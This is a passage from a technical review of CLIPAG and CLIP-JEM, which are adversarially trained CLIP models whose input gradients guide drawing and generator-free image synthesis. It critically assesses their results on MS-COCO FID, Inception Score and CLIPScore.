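None of these six papers evaluates input gradients. Yu and colleagues' attention maps are dot products between patches and text, not derivatives with respect to pixels. The closest observation comes from *Double Visual Defense*, which altered images to make LLaVA produce a chosen sentence about selling stocks. With the doubly trained models and a radius of 16/255, parts of the sentence seemed to appear in the altered images. Because the attack follows the input gradient, this suggests that the gradient contained recognizable shapes. However, there are only a few examples, and they concern a language model's output, not CLIP's match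 score.

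## CLIPAG: what its gradients show

Ganz and Elad fine-tuned CLIP on adversarial images to make its input gradients recognizable. They called the result CLIPAG, for CLIP with perceptually aligned gradients. Their examples show a clear change in the gradients. CLIPAG also guided a drawing program much better than ordinary CLIP did when the program scored only the drawing itself and not several randomly altered copies of it. They don't report how accurately CLIPAG classifies images, although research on robust CLIP models usually measures accuracy and doesn't examine input gradients.

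### Training on images and captions

Ganz and Elad started from a ViT-B/32 model released by OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP whose developers had trained this model on web images and captions. They froze the text encoder and fine-tuned the image encoder, which has 88 million weights. Their training data combined three sets of captioned images (SBU, CC3M and CC12M) with 4% of LAION-400M, or about 16 million further pairs. Each training step works as follows:

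1. Take a batch of images x with their captions t.
2. For each image, use five steps of PGD to search for the perturbation δ that most weakens the match between the image and its caption, within an L2 radius of 1.5.
3. Adjust the image encoder so that the altered images match their captions again.

This is the usual min-max problem with captions in place of class labels. As in CLIP's original training, the loss compares every image in the batch with every caption. Ganz and Elad accumulated gradients over ten smaller batches to reach an effective batch size of 40,960, compared with OpenAI's 32,768. They trained on eight A40 GPUs with a learning rate of 0.00002. Freezing the text encoder saved computation and gave the image encoder fixed targets.

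Captions matter here because they mention far more things than the 1,000 class names that TeCoA uses. For a small radius r, the largest drop that an L2 attack can cause in a match score is approximately

r ‖∇ₓs(x, t)‖₂

so training against the attack discourages large gradients. TeCoA does this only for differences between class scores, while CLIPAG does it for whatever the captions describe.

Ganz and Elad chose a small radius because they worried about catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns something new. They had far less computing power than OpenAI, and ordinary CLIP is so vulnerable that making it withstand strong attacks might require large changes to its weights. Aggarwal and colleagues had already found recognizable gradients in classifiers trained at very small radii. Ganz and Elad therefore hypothesized that a small radius would align CLIP's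 gradients and do less damage than the radii common in robustness research. They tested whether the gradients aligned, but not whether the small radius did less damage.

### How small the radius is

An L2 budget of 1.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image, changes each value by 1.5/√150,528, or about 1/255. In the other direction, a perturbation that moves every value by the full L-infinity radius ε has an L2 size of ε√150,528. This gives the largest L2 size that each of the common L-infinity limits allows:

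| L-infinity radius | Largest L2 size | Multiple of CLIPAG's radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2/255 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 4/255 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| 8/255 | 12.2 | 8.1 |

By this measure, CLIPAG's radius is about the same as the original TeCoA model's. It is half the smaller radius and a quarter of the larger one in the main FARE experiments, and a quarter of the radius used for the released QT-AFT models. It is also half the L2 radius of 3 that Santurkar and colleagues used for the classifier that generated their ImageNet pictures.

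The comparison makes CLIPAG's training look milder than it is, however, because an L2 attack doesn't have to spread its budget evenly. A ViT-B/32 model divides the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, each with 3,072 values. An attack that spends the whole budget on one patch can shift every value there by

1.5 / √3,072 ≈ 0.027 ≈ 7/255

An L-infinity limit of 1/255 prevents any pixel value from changing by more than 1/255 of its range. CLIPAG's L2 radius allows larger changes to individual values, and it also covers nearly every perturbation within the L-infinity limit. CLIPAG therefore trains against a wider range of attacks than a model trained at 1/255.

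For small perturbations, CLIPAG's L2 radius of 1.5 can be roughly converted to an L-infinity radius ε. The strongest L2 attack changes the score s by 1.5‖∇ₓs‖₂, and the strongest L-infinity attack changes it by ε‖∇ₓs‖₁. If the gradient's entries followed a normal distribution, the two changes would be equal at ε ≈ 1.2/255. The equivalent ε is larger if the gradient is concentrated in a few places, as one would expect when it follows an object's outline. CLIPAG's radius is therefore small compared with the 8/255 common for classifiers, but not unusually small for robust CLIP models.

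### The displayed gradients

Ganz and Elad checked whether the training had worked by computing the input gradient of the cosine similarity between an image and a text. They compared three versions of CLIP on ImageNet photographs and some cartoons. The ordinary model's gradients were blocky and meaningless. Smoothing that model with random noise made them less blocky and somewhat more recognizable. The gradients of CLIPAG, the adversarially trained model, matched the texts best.

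The smoothed model helps to settle whether training on noisy images or averaging over noisy copies made the gradients of Kaur and colleagues' classifier recognizable, which they had left open. Ganz and Elad describe smoothing the existing CLIP model and mention no training on noise, so averaging alone seems to help CLIP a little. It helps because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the parts that differ between noisy copies tend to cancel, while the parts that all the copies share remain. Adversarial training helps more, and it changes the encoder itself, so a single gradient is enough.

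The only evidence for these findings is the examples displayed in the paper. Ganz and Elad report no alignment score and no study in which people judged the gradients. They also don't say what noise level they used for smoothing, and a different level might have narrowed the difference between smoothing and adversarial training. The contrast with ordinary CLIP is large enough that a few examples are reasonable evidence of it, but they can't show how often CLIPAG's gradients are recognizable or for which kinds of text.

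It would also help to know how much the gradients depend on the text. A gradient that only traced the outlines in a photograph would look structured for any prompt, but would be of little use for turning the photograph into something else. A test could compute gradients for one photograph with several texts, then ask people to match each gradient with its text. If they did no better than chance, the gradients would reflect the photograph and not the text.

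### Three programs that draw with CLIP

A more practical test is whether the gradients help to make pictures. Several programs already made pictures with ordinary CLIP, using workarounds for problems with its gradients. Ganz and Elad replaced CLIP with CLIPAG in three of these programs, with and without some of the workarounds.

The simplest is CLIPDraw. Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021), in *CLIPDraw*, build a drawing from Bézier curves, smooth strokes whose shape depends on a few control points. Each curve has three to five control points, a thickness, a color and an opacity. The program scatters the curves at random over a white background and renders them as an image. It then adjusts them by gradient descent to raise the CLIP score for a prompt. The renderer is differentiable, so if c is the list of curve parameters and R is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to c, the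 chain rule gives

∇_c s = Rᵀ ∇ₓs

The input gradient ∇ₓs still determines every step, but a step can change the image only by moving or recoloring curves, so the rest of the gradient has no effect. In the main comparison, Frans and colleagues used 256 curves with five control points each. These have 3,840 adjustable numbers in total, about a fortieth of the number of pixel values. Curves can't easily reproduce unrelated changes to single pixels, so using them filters out much of the noise.

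CLIPDraw also uses multiview augmentation. At each step, it makes several copies of the drawing (eight in the main comparison), tilts each copy as if seen from a different angle, and crops and resizes it. It then adds up the scores of all the copies. Apart from a constant factor, the resulting gradient is

(1/D) Σ_d ∇ₓ s(A_d(x), t)

where D is the number of copies and A_d is the random alteration of copy d. A pattern that raises the score only when it lines up exactly with the encoder's patches will help in one copy and do nothing, or do harm, in the others. The shape of a cat still looks like a cat in nearly all of them.

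Frans and colleagues tested removing each of these measures separately. When they optimized pixels instead of curves but kept augmentation, they got interesting textures but no coherent arrangement of shapes and colors. When they kept the curves but turned off augmentation, they got adversarial drawings, which scored highly with ordinary CLIP but meant nothing to a person. Neither measure was enough by itself, at least in this set-up of 250 steps.

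VQGAN+CLIP uses a generator instead of curves. The generator, VQGAN, is already trained to turn a latent code into an image, and the program adjusts this code to raise the CLIP score. CLIPStyler changes the style of a photograph to match a text such as "oil painting". It trains a small style network for each photograph, using several CLIP-based losses and multiview augmentation.

### CLIPAG in CLIPDraw

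Ganz and Elad tested CLIPDraw with 100 artistic prompts that ChatGPT wrote based on the examples in the CLIPDraw paper. They made drawings with ordinary CLIP and with CLIPAG, each with and without augmentation. They then used two other CLIP models, one based on ConvNext, a convolutional network, and the other on ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, to measure how well the drawings matched their prompts. The measure was retrieval precision, which would be 1% for random guessing.

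Another model, trained on more than 250,000 photographs rated by people, scored how attractive each drawing was. The last column of the table shows how often each encoder's drawing got the higher score.

| Encoder | Augmentation | Similarity, ConvNext | Retrieval, ConvNext | Similarity, ViT-H/14 | Retrieval, ViT-H/14 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 27.1 | 2% | 18.1 | 1% | 22% |
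| CLIPAG | No | 32.1 | 19% | 26.3 | 32% | 78% |
| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 35.4 | 31% | 31.6 | 70% | 34% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 36.0 | 52% | 32.0 | 72% | 66% |

Without augmentation, drawings made with ordinary CLIP could be matched to their prompts no more often than chance. CLIPAG raised retrieval precision from 2% to 19% as measured by one judge and from 1% to 32% as measured by the other. This is the best numerical evidence that adversarial training improved the gradients, because the two runs differed only in the encoder.

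With augmentation, CLIPAG's lead shrinks on three of the four measures. Its lead in similarity falls from 5.0 to 0.6 with ConvNext as the judge and from 8.2 to 0.4 with ViT-H/14. Its lead in retrieval precision with ViT-H/14 falls from 31 percentage points to 2, which is well within the sampling error for 100 drawings. With ConvNext, however, the retrieval lead grows from 17 points to 21 (52% precision against 31%).

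The shrinking lead suggests that adversarial training and augmentation reduce much of the same noise, so a better encoder helps less when augmentation has already removed most of it. Adversarial training makes the encoder less sensitive to small patterns of pixel changes. Augmentation doesn't change the encoder, but it cancels many of those patterns by averaging over different views.

The table also compares the two remedies on their own. Ordinary CLIP with augmentation reached 31% and 70%, while CLIPAG without augmentation reached only 19% and 32%, so augmentation was the more effective remedy. Ordinary CLIP must contain a good deal of usable information about how things look, even though a single gradient doesn't show it, and CLIPAG's gradients must still contain a good deal that doesn't help. Ganz and Elad (2024) later came to a similar view in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based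 CLIP*, writing that CLIPAG's reliance on augmentation when generating images from pixels suggests that its gradients are not informative enough for realistic images from single views.

CLIPAG needs less compute per drawing because, without augmentation, the encoder processes one image at every step instead of eight copies. But the model needs adversarial training first, and at present the drawings made without augmentation are clearly worse.

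Differences in the encoders' original training may account for part of CLIPAG's lead. Frans and colleagues built CLIPDraw on OpenAI's CLIP model, and Ganz and Elad describe replacing that model with CLIPAG in the official code. CLIPAG started as an OpenCLIP model, so the two encoders were probably trained on different images before CLIPAG's adversarial training. Both judges are OpenCLIP models trained on LAION data, as CLIPAG's starting model was, and they might give higher scores to drawings guided by an encoder with similar training. This could contribute to the 21-point lead with augmentation, but it is unlikely to explain the results without augmentation, where ordinary CLIP did no better than chance. A better control would be the same OpenCLIP model fine-tuned on the same captions without any attacks.

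The preference scores need similar care because they came from a model rather than people. The model is itself a CLIP model with an added output layer, trained on ratings of photographs. With augmentation, the average score rose from 4.14 to 4.31 on a scale from 1 to 10. CLIPAG's drawings won 66% of the comparisons, but the margin seems to have usually been small.

### VQGAN+CLIP and CLIPStyler

To test VQGAN+CLIP, Ganz and Elad drew 100 random captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions, and generated an image for each caption with each encoder. The average similarity between image and caption, measured with ViT-H/14, rose from 33.4 with ordinary CLIP to 34.3 with CLIPAG, a difference of about 0.009 in the cosine. They give no margin of error, but they point out that ViT-H/14 is not robust and so probably has more in common with ordinary CLIP,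 which would put CLIPAG at a disadvantage.

A small gain is to be expected, because the generator already limits the search to images it can produce, which makes the encoder's gradient less likely to misdirect the search. This can still happen with a generator, as with the dog that Liu and colleagues got CLIP to score highly as a cat.

For CLIPStyler, Ganz and Elad show only examples, with prompts such as "Burning", "Cubism" and "Green Crystal". With the style network in place, they found CLIPAG's results more convincing than those of ordinary CLIP. Without the network, they judged that ordinary CLIP failed completely, while CLIPAG still changed the style recognizably. As with CLIPDraw, CLIPAG helped most after they had removed a workaround. Style transfer is easier than making a picture from nothing, though, because the photograph already supplies the objects and their arrangement.

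### Heatmaps

Recognizable gradients might also help explain what an encoder responds to. Ganz and Elad tested this with GradCAM, which multiplies the features in one of a network's deep layers by the gradient of the score with respect to those features. This produces a heatmap of the image regions that contributed to the score. In a ViT-B/32 model the map is coarse because the encoder divides the image into only 7 by 7 patches. GradCAM also generally works less well with vision transformers than with the convolutional networks it was designed for.

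The paper shows heatmaps for four ImageNet photographs, with the targets "dog", "parrot", "cars" and "monkey". CLIPAG's heatmaps covered the objects better than those of ordinary CLIP. Ganz and Elad then attacked the photographs with 20 steps of PGD at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. The attack lowered the score for a description such as "a cat" and raised the score for its negation, "not a cat". Ordinary CLIP's heatmaps changed a great deal and CLIPAG's much less, even though this attack can be eight times as large in the L2 norm as the attacks CLIPAG was trained on.

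These heatmaps are limited evidence about input gradients, because GradCAM uses the gradient at a deep layer, which could become more orderly without any change in how the pixel gradient looks. There are also only four photographs. Aggarwal and colleagues measured how often their classifiers located a bird within an accurate bounding box, and CLIPAG could have included a similar measurement.

A later paper, *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025), combined label-free adversarial training with a norm penalty to make CLIP easier to interpret. Gong and colleagues evaluated the result with feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the output, and with network dissection, which checks whether single neurons respond to concepts that people can name. They report significant improvements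 on both, which they say carry over to other datasets and to language models that use the encoder. Because their method differs from CLIPAG's, these results support the general idea that adversarial training makes CLIP easier to interpret, but they don't confirm Ganz and Elad's particular heatmaps.

### Architecture and radius

To find out whether the effect depends on the ViT-B/32 model or on the L2 radius of 1.5, Ganz and Elad trained several variants for a shorter time. They didn't compare the variants' gradients directly. Instead, they used each one to make pictures from text by adjusting pixels and then looked at the pictures:

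| Encoder | Training radius | What they observed |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | L2, 1.5 | The most pleasing pictures |
| ViT-B/32 | L-infinity, 2/255 | Similar pictures, slightly less pleasing |
| ViT-B/16 | L-infinity, 2/255 | Some visual artifacts |
| ConvNext | L-infinity, 2/255 | Much more saturated colors |

All four produced satisfactory pictures for the five prompts shown. ConvNext is a convolutional network, so the effect is not limited to vision transformers. ViT-B/16 divides the image into smaller patches than ViT-B/32, and Ganz and Elad suggest that it therefore makes finer changes, some of which appear as artifacts.

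The comparison gives little evidence about which radius is best. The two ViT-B/32 models differ in both the norm and the size of the attack, since 2/255 allows an L2 size of up to 3.0. A preference for the L2 model's pictures could come from either difference, or from chance. Srinivas and colleagues found that as robust training grew stronger, the gradients of classifiers became more like those of a diffusion model, then less so. Testing whether CLIP does the same would require models with the same norm and training, at radii both below and above 1.5.

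### The missing accuracy figure

The CLIPAG paper and its appendices don't report zero-shot classification accuracy, either on clean images or under attack. Comparing this accuracy on standard datasets before and after the training would be the obvious way to check whether the small radius protected CLIP's general abilities, as Ganz and Elad intended. They say their objective is to align the gradients and not to make CLIP robust, which explains why they reported other results.

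Nobody else seems to have reported CLIPAG's zero-shot accuracy. Ganz and Elad promised in the supplement to make the code and trained model public, but the paper's conference page links to neither, and no public copy of the model has turned up. For their 2024 paper, they trained another version of CLIPAG with a larger ConvNext encoder and evaluated the images it generates, but that paper doesn't give its zero-shot accuracy either.

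The best available estimate of CLIPAG's loss in clean accuracy comes from AdvFLYP, the method of Xing and colleagues, without its added penalties. That model is also a ViT-B/32, trained contrastively on attacked web images at a radius comparable to CLIPAG's. Its clean accuracy averaged 54.3% over 14 datasets, compared with 62.0% for ordinary CLIP, so a loss of several points is plausible for CLIPAG. The loss could be smaller, because CLIPAG trained on many more image-caption pairs and in much larger batches, or larger, because an L2 attack can concentrate its changes in one part of the image. With augmentation, ViT-H/14 matched 72% of CLIPAG's drawings to the right one of 100 prompts, so CLIPAG must still recognize much of what the prompts describe. But a model that guides a drawing of a flower well can still confuse one species with another, and TeCoA and FARE lost much of their accuracy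 on such fine distinctions.

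## CLIPAG: making images from text without a generator

In the drawing programs, CLIPAG's gradients could change an image only within the limits set by curves, a generator or an existing photograph. In a further experiment, Ganz and Elad removed these limits and used the gradients to change pixels directly. Many of the resulting pictures clearly show what the prompt describes, but as a set they have a larger Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from real photographs than a 2017 generator's images do.

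### From colored blobs to a picture

A free-form prompt doesn't come with a set of class photographs from which to make a starting image, as Santurkar and colleagues had. Ganz and Elad therefore prepared starting images for 200 classes and used CLIP to choose among them:

1. Shrink the photographs in Tiny-ImageNet to 16 by 16 pixels and fit a Gaussian mixture to them, with one normal distribution for each of the 200 classes.
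2. Draw the same number of random images from each distribution and enlarge them to 224 by 224 pixels.
3. Keep the image with the highest CLIP score for the prompt.
4. Copy the image several times and alter each copy at random, by cropping it and by applying DiffAugment, which changes colors, shifts the picture and blanks out patches.
5. Average the gradients of the match score over the copies and change the pixels to raise the score.
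6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the image has had 1,000 updates.

Steps 4 and 5 are a form of the multiview augmentation that CLIPDraw uses. CLIPAG's weights stay fixed. Santurkar and colleagues kept each image within an L2 distance of 40 from its starting point, but Ganz and Elad mention no such limit. They also left out the extra losses that other CLIP-based programs use, such as a penalty on differences between neighboring pixels, so only CLIPAG's gradient and the random alterations keep the picture from filling with noise.

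The starting image is 16 by 16 pixels in color, so it has only 768 values, about 0.5% as many as the final picture. It can suggest a bright area above a dark one, but it can't show the outline of an object. Ganz and Elad describe these starting images as unrealistic and made up mainly of colorful blobs.

Ganz and Elad give an example with the prompt "The tower in town has a clock displayed on it." The process starts from the blob that best matches the prompt. They show the picture partway through and at the end, along with pictures for three other prompts. The intermediate pictures generally contained most of the main features already, and later updates mostly added detail. The finished tower picture also contained the written words "town" and "tower".

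The starting image and the alterations are random, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. Ganz and Elad made six versions for each of two prompts to show this variation. They also found that starting a prompt with "oil painting of" or "a pencil drawing of" strongly changed the style.

### Scores on MS-COCO

For the main test, Ganz and Elad generated 30,000 images from captions in the MS-COCO validation set. According to *CogView2* (2022), DALL-E, OpenAI's first text-to-image model, popularized this kind of test.

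Ganz and Elad compared CLIPAG with five older systems. StackGAN and AttnGAN are generative adversarial networks, which learn to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. DALL-E and CogView produce an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. GLIDE is a diffusion model.

| System | Year | Parameters | Inception Score | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
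| StackGAN | 2016 | not given | 8.5 | 74.1 | not given |
| AttnGAN | 2017 | 230 million | 23.3 | 35.5 | 27.7 |
| DALL-E | 2021 | 12 billion | 17.9 | 27.5 | not given |
| CogView | 2021 | 4 billion | 18.2 | 27.1 | 33.2 |
| GLIDE | 2021 | 6 billion | not given | 12.2 | not given |
| CLIPAG | 2023 | 150 million | 18.7 | 42.3 | 34.7 |

The three measures rank CLIPAG very differently. Ganz and Elad point out that its Inception Score is higher than those of DALL-E and CogView, although CLIPAG is a much smaller model and was never trained to generate images. But its lead over DALL-E is only 0.8 points, and AttnGAN scored higher than all three. *NÜWA* (2021) reports the same scores for DALL-E and CogView, and introduced another generator that CLIPAG's table omits. That generator had an Inception Score of 27.2 and an FID of 12.9, but *CogView2* lists it as fine-tuned on MS-COCO.

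Another reason to doubt the Inception Score here is that CLIPAG's images, like Santurkar and colleagues' samples, come from following a network's gradient, which can make the Inception classifier overconfident. Both sets of images beat a trained generator on Inception Score but had a much worse FID.

CLIPAG beats only StackGAN on FID. AttnGAN had the advantage of training on MS-COCO, but DALL-E and GLIDE did not. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) report that people judged GLIDE's images more photorealistic than DALL-E's 87% of the time, even though CLIP had first picked the best of many DALL-E samples. GLIDE and DALL-E are about 15 FID points apart, and CLIPAG is another 15 points behind DALL-E. Equal gaps in FID may not look equally large to people, but the gap between CLIPAG and DALL-E probably reflects a real difference in image quality.

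Ganz and Elad suggest that CLIPAG's FID is poor because it tends to make colorful, artistic pictures, while MS-COCO consists of ordinary photographs. FID does penalize a difference in style, and *CogView2* reports a large improvement in FID from fine-tuning on MS-COCO. Ganz and Elad thought better prompts might help but did not test this. Since a prefix can turn CLIPAG's pictures into pencil drawings, adding "a photo of" to every caption would have been an easy first test.

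None of these baselines was the best available when CLIPAG appeared in 2023. DALL-E 2 had reached an FID of 10.9 in 2022, and the later comparison by Ganz and Elad gives 9.1 for the 2023 model GigaGAN. The CLIPAG paper says that its images don't rival those of the leading systems.

Generators have since improved further. In *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026) describe text-to-image generation as widely accessible and say recent models produce photorealistic pictures. They regard latent diffusion models, which remove noise from a compressed version of the image, as the state of the art. CLIPAG now has little practical use for making pictures, but it is still of interest as evidence about what an encoder's gradients contain.

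### Where the pictures go wrong

Many of CLIPAG's pictures look like cartoons. Ganz and Elad suspect that words such as "magical" in the prompt cause this, and one of their examples is "A magical underwater palace with mermaids and colorful coral reefs". But the same row of cartoonish examples includes "A peaceful countryside scene with rolling hills and a farmhouse", which contains no such word. The score may be part of the cause, because it measures how well the picture matches the text. A drawing of a farmhouse can match "farmhouse" as well as a photograph does, so nothing in the procedure favors a photograph unless the prompt asks for one.

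The colors can also be too strong. The main model tended to produce colorful pictures, and the version built on ConvNext produced much more saturated ones.

Sometimes CLIPAG writes words from the prompt into the picture. Besides "town" and "tower", Ganz and Elad saw an attempt at "fiesta" in a picture of "A vibrant fiesta with dancing, music, and traditional costumes." CLIP responds strongly to writing in images, so placing the wrong word over a picture can mislead it. *Scendi Score* (2024), which uses CLIP embeddings to measure how varied generated images are, reports that when images had words such as "cassette player" written over them, the main differences between their embeddings reflected the words and not the objects. Writing "tower" in a picture can therefore raise its score for a prompt about a tower. A person can read the word, so the gradient is recognizable in a sense, but it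 hasn't improved the picture of the tower.

The most serious failures are incoherent scenes. Ganz and Elad give four examples, with prompts for an old woman on a bench with her hand raised, two chefs at work while a colleague is on the phone, a bathroom, and a kitchen counter beside a stove. The parts of people and furnished rooms have to fit together in a particular way. Most of the successful examples are landscapes and street scenes, such as "A picturesque village nestled in the mountains", where a misplaced house matters little. In their later paper, Ganz and Elad note that CLIP is known to be weak at spatial relations. The random crops may make things worse, because each crop has to match the whole caption, which favors pictures that repeat the stove and the counter in several places.

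The four failed prompts also resemble typical MS-COCO captions, while the successful ones are mostly more picturesque. If CLIPAG often fails on MS-COCO-style captions, its FID of 42.3 is partly due to incoherent scenes, and making the images look more like photographs would only partly improve it.

### How far the method is generator-free

CLIPAG is "generator-free" in the narrow sense that no network in the procedure takes a text or a code and outputs a picture, and Ganz and Elad don't train any part of it to make images. The pictures still depend on information about images from several other sources.

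The Gaussian mixture that supplies the starting image is, strictly speaking, a generative model, because Ganz and Elad fit it to photographs and then draw new images from it. It is a very weak one, and they tested whether the method needs it by starting from random noise. Their prompts included "A surrealist painting merging dreamlike elements with reality" and "A wire sculpture capturing the grace of a ballet dancer". They judged the results meaningful with either start.

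Starting from noise is the more informative test of CLIPAG's gradients. Random noise contains no outlines and no hint of the prompt, so any recognizable content must have come from the updates. The results therefore show that the gradients depend on the text and don't just follow edges already in the picture, which the displayed gradients of photographs left unclear. They also show that adversarial training on ordinary web images can give an encoder useful gradients for inputs that look nothing like those images.

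The mixture may still make a difference. Ganz and Elad report no scores for images that started from noise, so the mixture's effect on the FID of 42.3 is unknown. The test's prompts also ask for a painting, a sculpture and an illustration, which leave more room for odd shapes than a photograph of a kitchen does.

The random augmentations contribute much more. They build in the assumption that a picture should still match its text after cropping, shifting or recoloring. When Ganz and Elad later retested the method with a larger encoder, the FID was 47.6 with augmentation and 82.0 without it.

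Frans and colleagues found that augmentation alone was not enough when they optimized pixels with ordinary CLIP, but they used only 250 steps and a different program. The natural control is to run ordinary CLIP through CLIPAG's whole procedure, with the same starting images, augmentations and 1,000 steps. Ganz and Elad don't report this experiment, so the MS-COCO scores don't show how much of the result is due to adversarial training. The omission matters because other researchers have since made images with ordinary CLIP.

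Most of the information about what castles or waterfalls look like must come from CLIP's pre-training. CLIPAG's starting model was trained on LAION-2B, which contains about two billion captioned images. The adversarial fine-tuning used roughly 30 million image-caption pairs, and the Gaussian mixture used the 100,000 small photographs in Tiny-ImageNet. CLIPAG therefore requires more data and computation than one might expect from its 150 million parameters. It avoids training a generator, but it relies on an encoder trained on a great deal of data and has to run a new search for every image. The MS-COCO test alone required 30 million updates, each with several copies of the image.

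More exactly, CLIPAG makes images without a trained decoder. This is still notable, because CLIP was originally trained only to match pictures with captions.

### Why a CLIP score is a weak judge

CLIPAG's best results are on measures that use CLIP. Its CLIPScore of 34.7 on MS-COCO is the highest in the table. In a separate test, Ganz and Elad generated images for the same 100 MS-COCO captions that they had used with VQGAN+CLIP, and scored them with OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 model:

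| Method | Similarity to the caption |
|---|---|
| VQGAN guided by ordinary CLIP | 33.4 |
| VQGAN guided by CLIPAG | 34.3 |
| CLIPAG changing pixels directly | 36.8 |

If the scores are cosine similarities multiplied by 100, as in *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (2024), direct optimization has a cosine similarity 0.025 higher than VQGAN with CLIPAG. Taken at face value, this means that using the generator made the images match the caption less well.

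CLIPAG's procedure only raises a CLIP score, so a high final score shows that the optimization worked, but not necessarily that the picture improved. With ordinary CLIP, the score can rise without any improvement in the picture. In their later paper, Ganz and Elad measured ordinary CLIP's average score for images of pure noise, then changed each pixel value by at most 2/255. The score rose from 0.203 to 0.304, about the same as for pictures from Imagic, a capable image-editing program (0.303).

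D'Orazio and colleagues list an even more extreme case, a method that optimizes pixels against ordinary CLIP and has a similarity of 61.4. This is far above the range of about 0 to 40 that Hessel and colleagues usually found for CLIP's cosines. The method's FID is 140.1, far worse than CLIPAG's 42.3. D'Orazio and colleagues conclude that it overfits to the target embedding.

Ganz and Elad's main defense is the same as for the two VQGAN runs. They argue that because a separate, non-robust model scores the images, any bias should favor ordinary CLIP. This is reasonable for comparing 33.4 with 34.3, where the same generator limited both searches, but it doesn't carry over to the 36.8. CLIPAG guided the searches that scored 34.3 and 36.8, and the main difference is that the one that scored 36.8 could change any pixel. A freer search has more ways to raise the score, including some that don't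 improve the picture. Ganz and Elad also don't say whether the two methods took the same number of steps.

A separate judge can share the guide's weaknesses, especially when both models learned from the same collection of images, as these did. If both respond to written words, spelling "tower" in the picture will raise both scores. Adversarial training against small pixel changes wouldn't necessarily remove such a weakness, which would be common to CLIP models. *SelfEval* (2023) raises a related concern, hypothesizing that images from generators that use CLIP's text encoder carry traces of that encoder and so get higher scores from the same CLIP model.

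Nichol and colleagues ran the most useful test of whether it is enough to evaluate images with a different model from the one that guided them. They steered the diffusion model GLIDE in two ways. CLIP guidance follows the gradient of a CLIP score while GLIDE removes noise. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between GLIDE's predictions with and without the caption, and uses no CLIP score. For CLIP guidance, they trained their own ViT-L model on noisy images, then scored the results with OpenAI's public ViT-B/16 model.

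CLIP guidance raised the judge's score much more than classifier-free guidance did. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the judge, so they asked people to compare the images. People preferred classifier-free guidance. The published ratings imply that they would choose its images about 62% of the time for matching the caption and 71% for photorealism. The CLIP score had favored the method people liked less, even though the guide and judge were separate models.

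Following CLIP's gradient was still useful. By the same ratings, people would choose CLIP-guided images over unguided ones about 69% of the time for matching the caption. A rise in CLIP score can therefore exaggerate a real improvement. The exaggeration may be smaller with CLIPAG's robust gradients than with those of GLIDE's CLIP model, which was trained on noisy images but not on adversarial ones. No one has tested this with human raters.

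The MS-COCO score of 34.7 is harder to interpret than the score of 36.8, because Ganz and Elad don't name the CLIP model used to compute it. The scores for AttnGAN and CogView match those in *NÜWA*, so they probably come from earlier work. Different CLIP models can give different cosines for the same image, as they did for the drawings in the CLIPDraw test, and CLIPAG's cosine is only 0.015 higher than CogView's.

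*A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) recommends that researchers record which scores influenced the training and selection of images, then evaluate the images with other measures. For CLIPAG, the only such measures are the FID and the Inception Score, and CLIPAG does much worse than DALL-E on the more reliable of the two. The score of 36.8 is decent evidence that CLIPAG's pictures contain content related to their captions, but it doesn't show that they match them better than VQGAN's pictures do.

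## CLIP-JEM: training CLIP on its own failed images

CLIPAG trains on photographs and slightly altered copies of them, but never on the pictures that gradient ascent later produces, so training doesn't lower the scores of pictures that fit the text but look like a jumble. In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024, revised 2025), Ganz and Elad add such pictures to the training. Their model, CLIP-JEM, generates an image for a caption by following its own gradient, then learns to score that image below the real photograph.

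On MS-COCO, images generated by following CLIP-JEM's gradient without augmentation had an FID of 26.7, compared with 82.0 for a CLIPAG model with the same encoder (lower is better).

### Energy-based models

An energy-based model gives every image x a number E(x), its energy, and treats images with low energy as more probable:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the total of exp(−E(x)) over all possible images, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z for images of a realistic size, but it is the same for every image, so it drops out when one asks how to make an image more probable:

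∇ₓ log p(x) = −∇ₓE(x)

Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images that the model itself produces. If θ stands for the weights, the gradient of the training loss is

the average of ∇_θ E(x) over real images − the average of ∇_θ E(x̃) over the model's own images x̃

When the two sets of images no longer differ, the averages cancel and the weights stop changing. The usual way to produce the model's own images is Langevin dynamics, which starts from random noise and repeats the step

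xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (α/2) ∇ₓE(xₖ) + fresh Gaussian noise of variance α

The added noise keeps the process from settling in the nearest low-energy image. Training is slow and often unstable because it constantly requires new images, and producing good ones takes hundreds of steps.

A joint energy model, or JEM, is a classifier that also works as an energy-based model. Grathwohl and colleagues proposed it in 2019. If f_y(x) is the classifier's score for class y, the energy of an image with that label is −f_y(x), and the energy of the image alone is

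E(x) = −log Σ_y exp(f_y(x))

Ordinary classifier training doesn't determine the amount common to all the class scores. In a joint energy model, the energy depends on this amount, so energy training determines it. Such models had worked mainly on small images, such as those in CIFAR-10. Ganz and Elad set out to extend them to CLIP, using captions in place of class labels.

### How CLIP-JEM trains

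The energy of an image x with a text t is the negative of CLIP's match score:

E(x, t) = −s(x, t)

Lowering the energy of an image therefore means following CLIP's input gradient upward, just as in CLIPAG. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of real images with their captions from DataComp, a large collection of web data.
2. As for CLIPAG, use five steps of PGD to weaken each image's match with its caption, but within a radius of 3.0. CLIP's usual loss on the altered images is the adversarial loss, L_adv.
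3. For a smaller batch of captions, start from uniformly random pixel values and take 50 steps that raise the match score. Before computing each gradient, add a little noise to the image.
4. Compute the energy loss, L_energy, which is low when each caption matches its real image better than it matches any other real image or any of the drawn ones.
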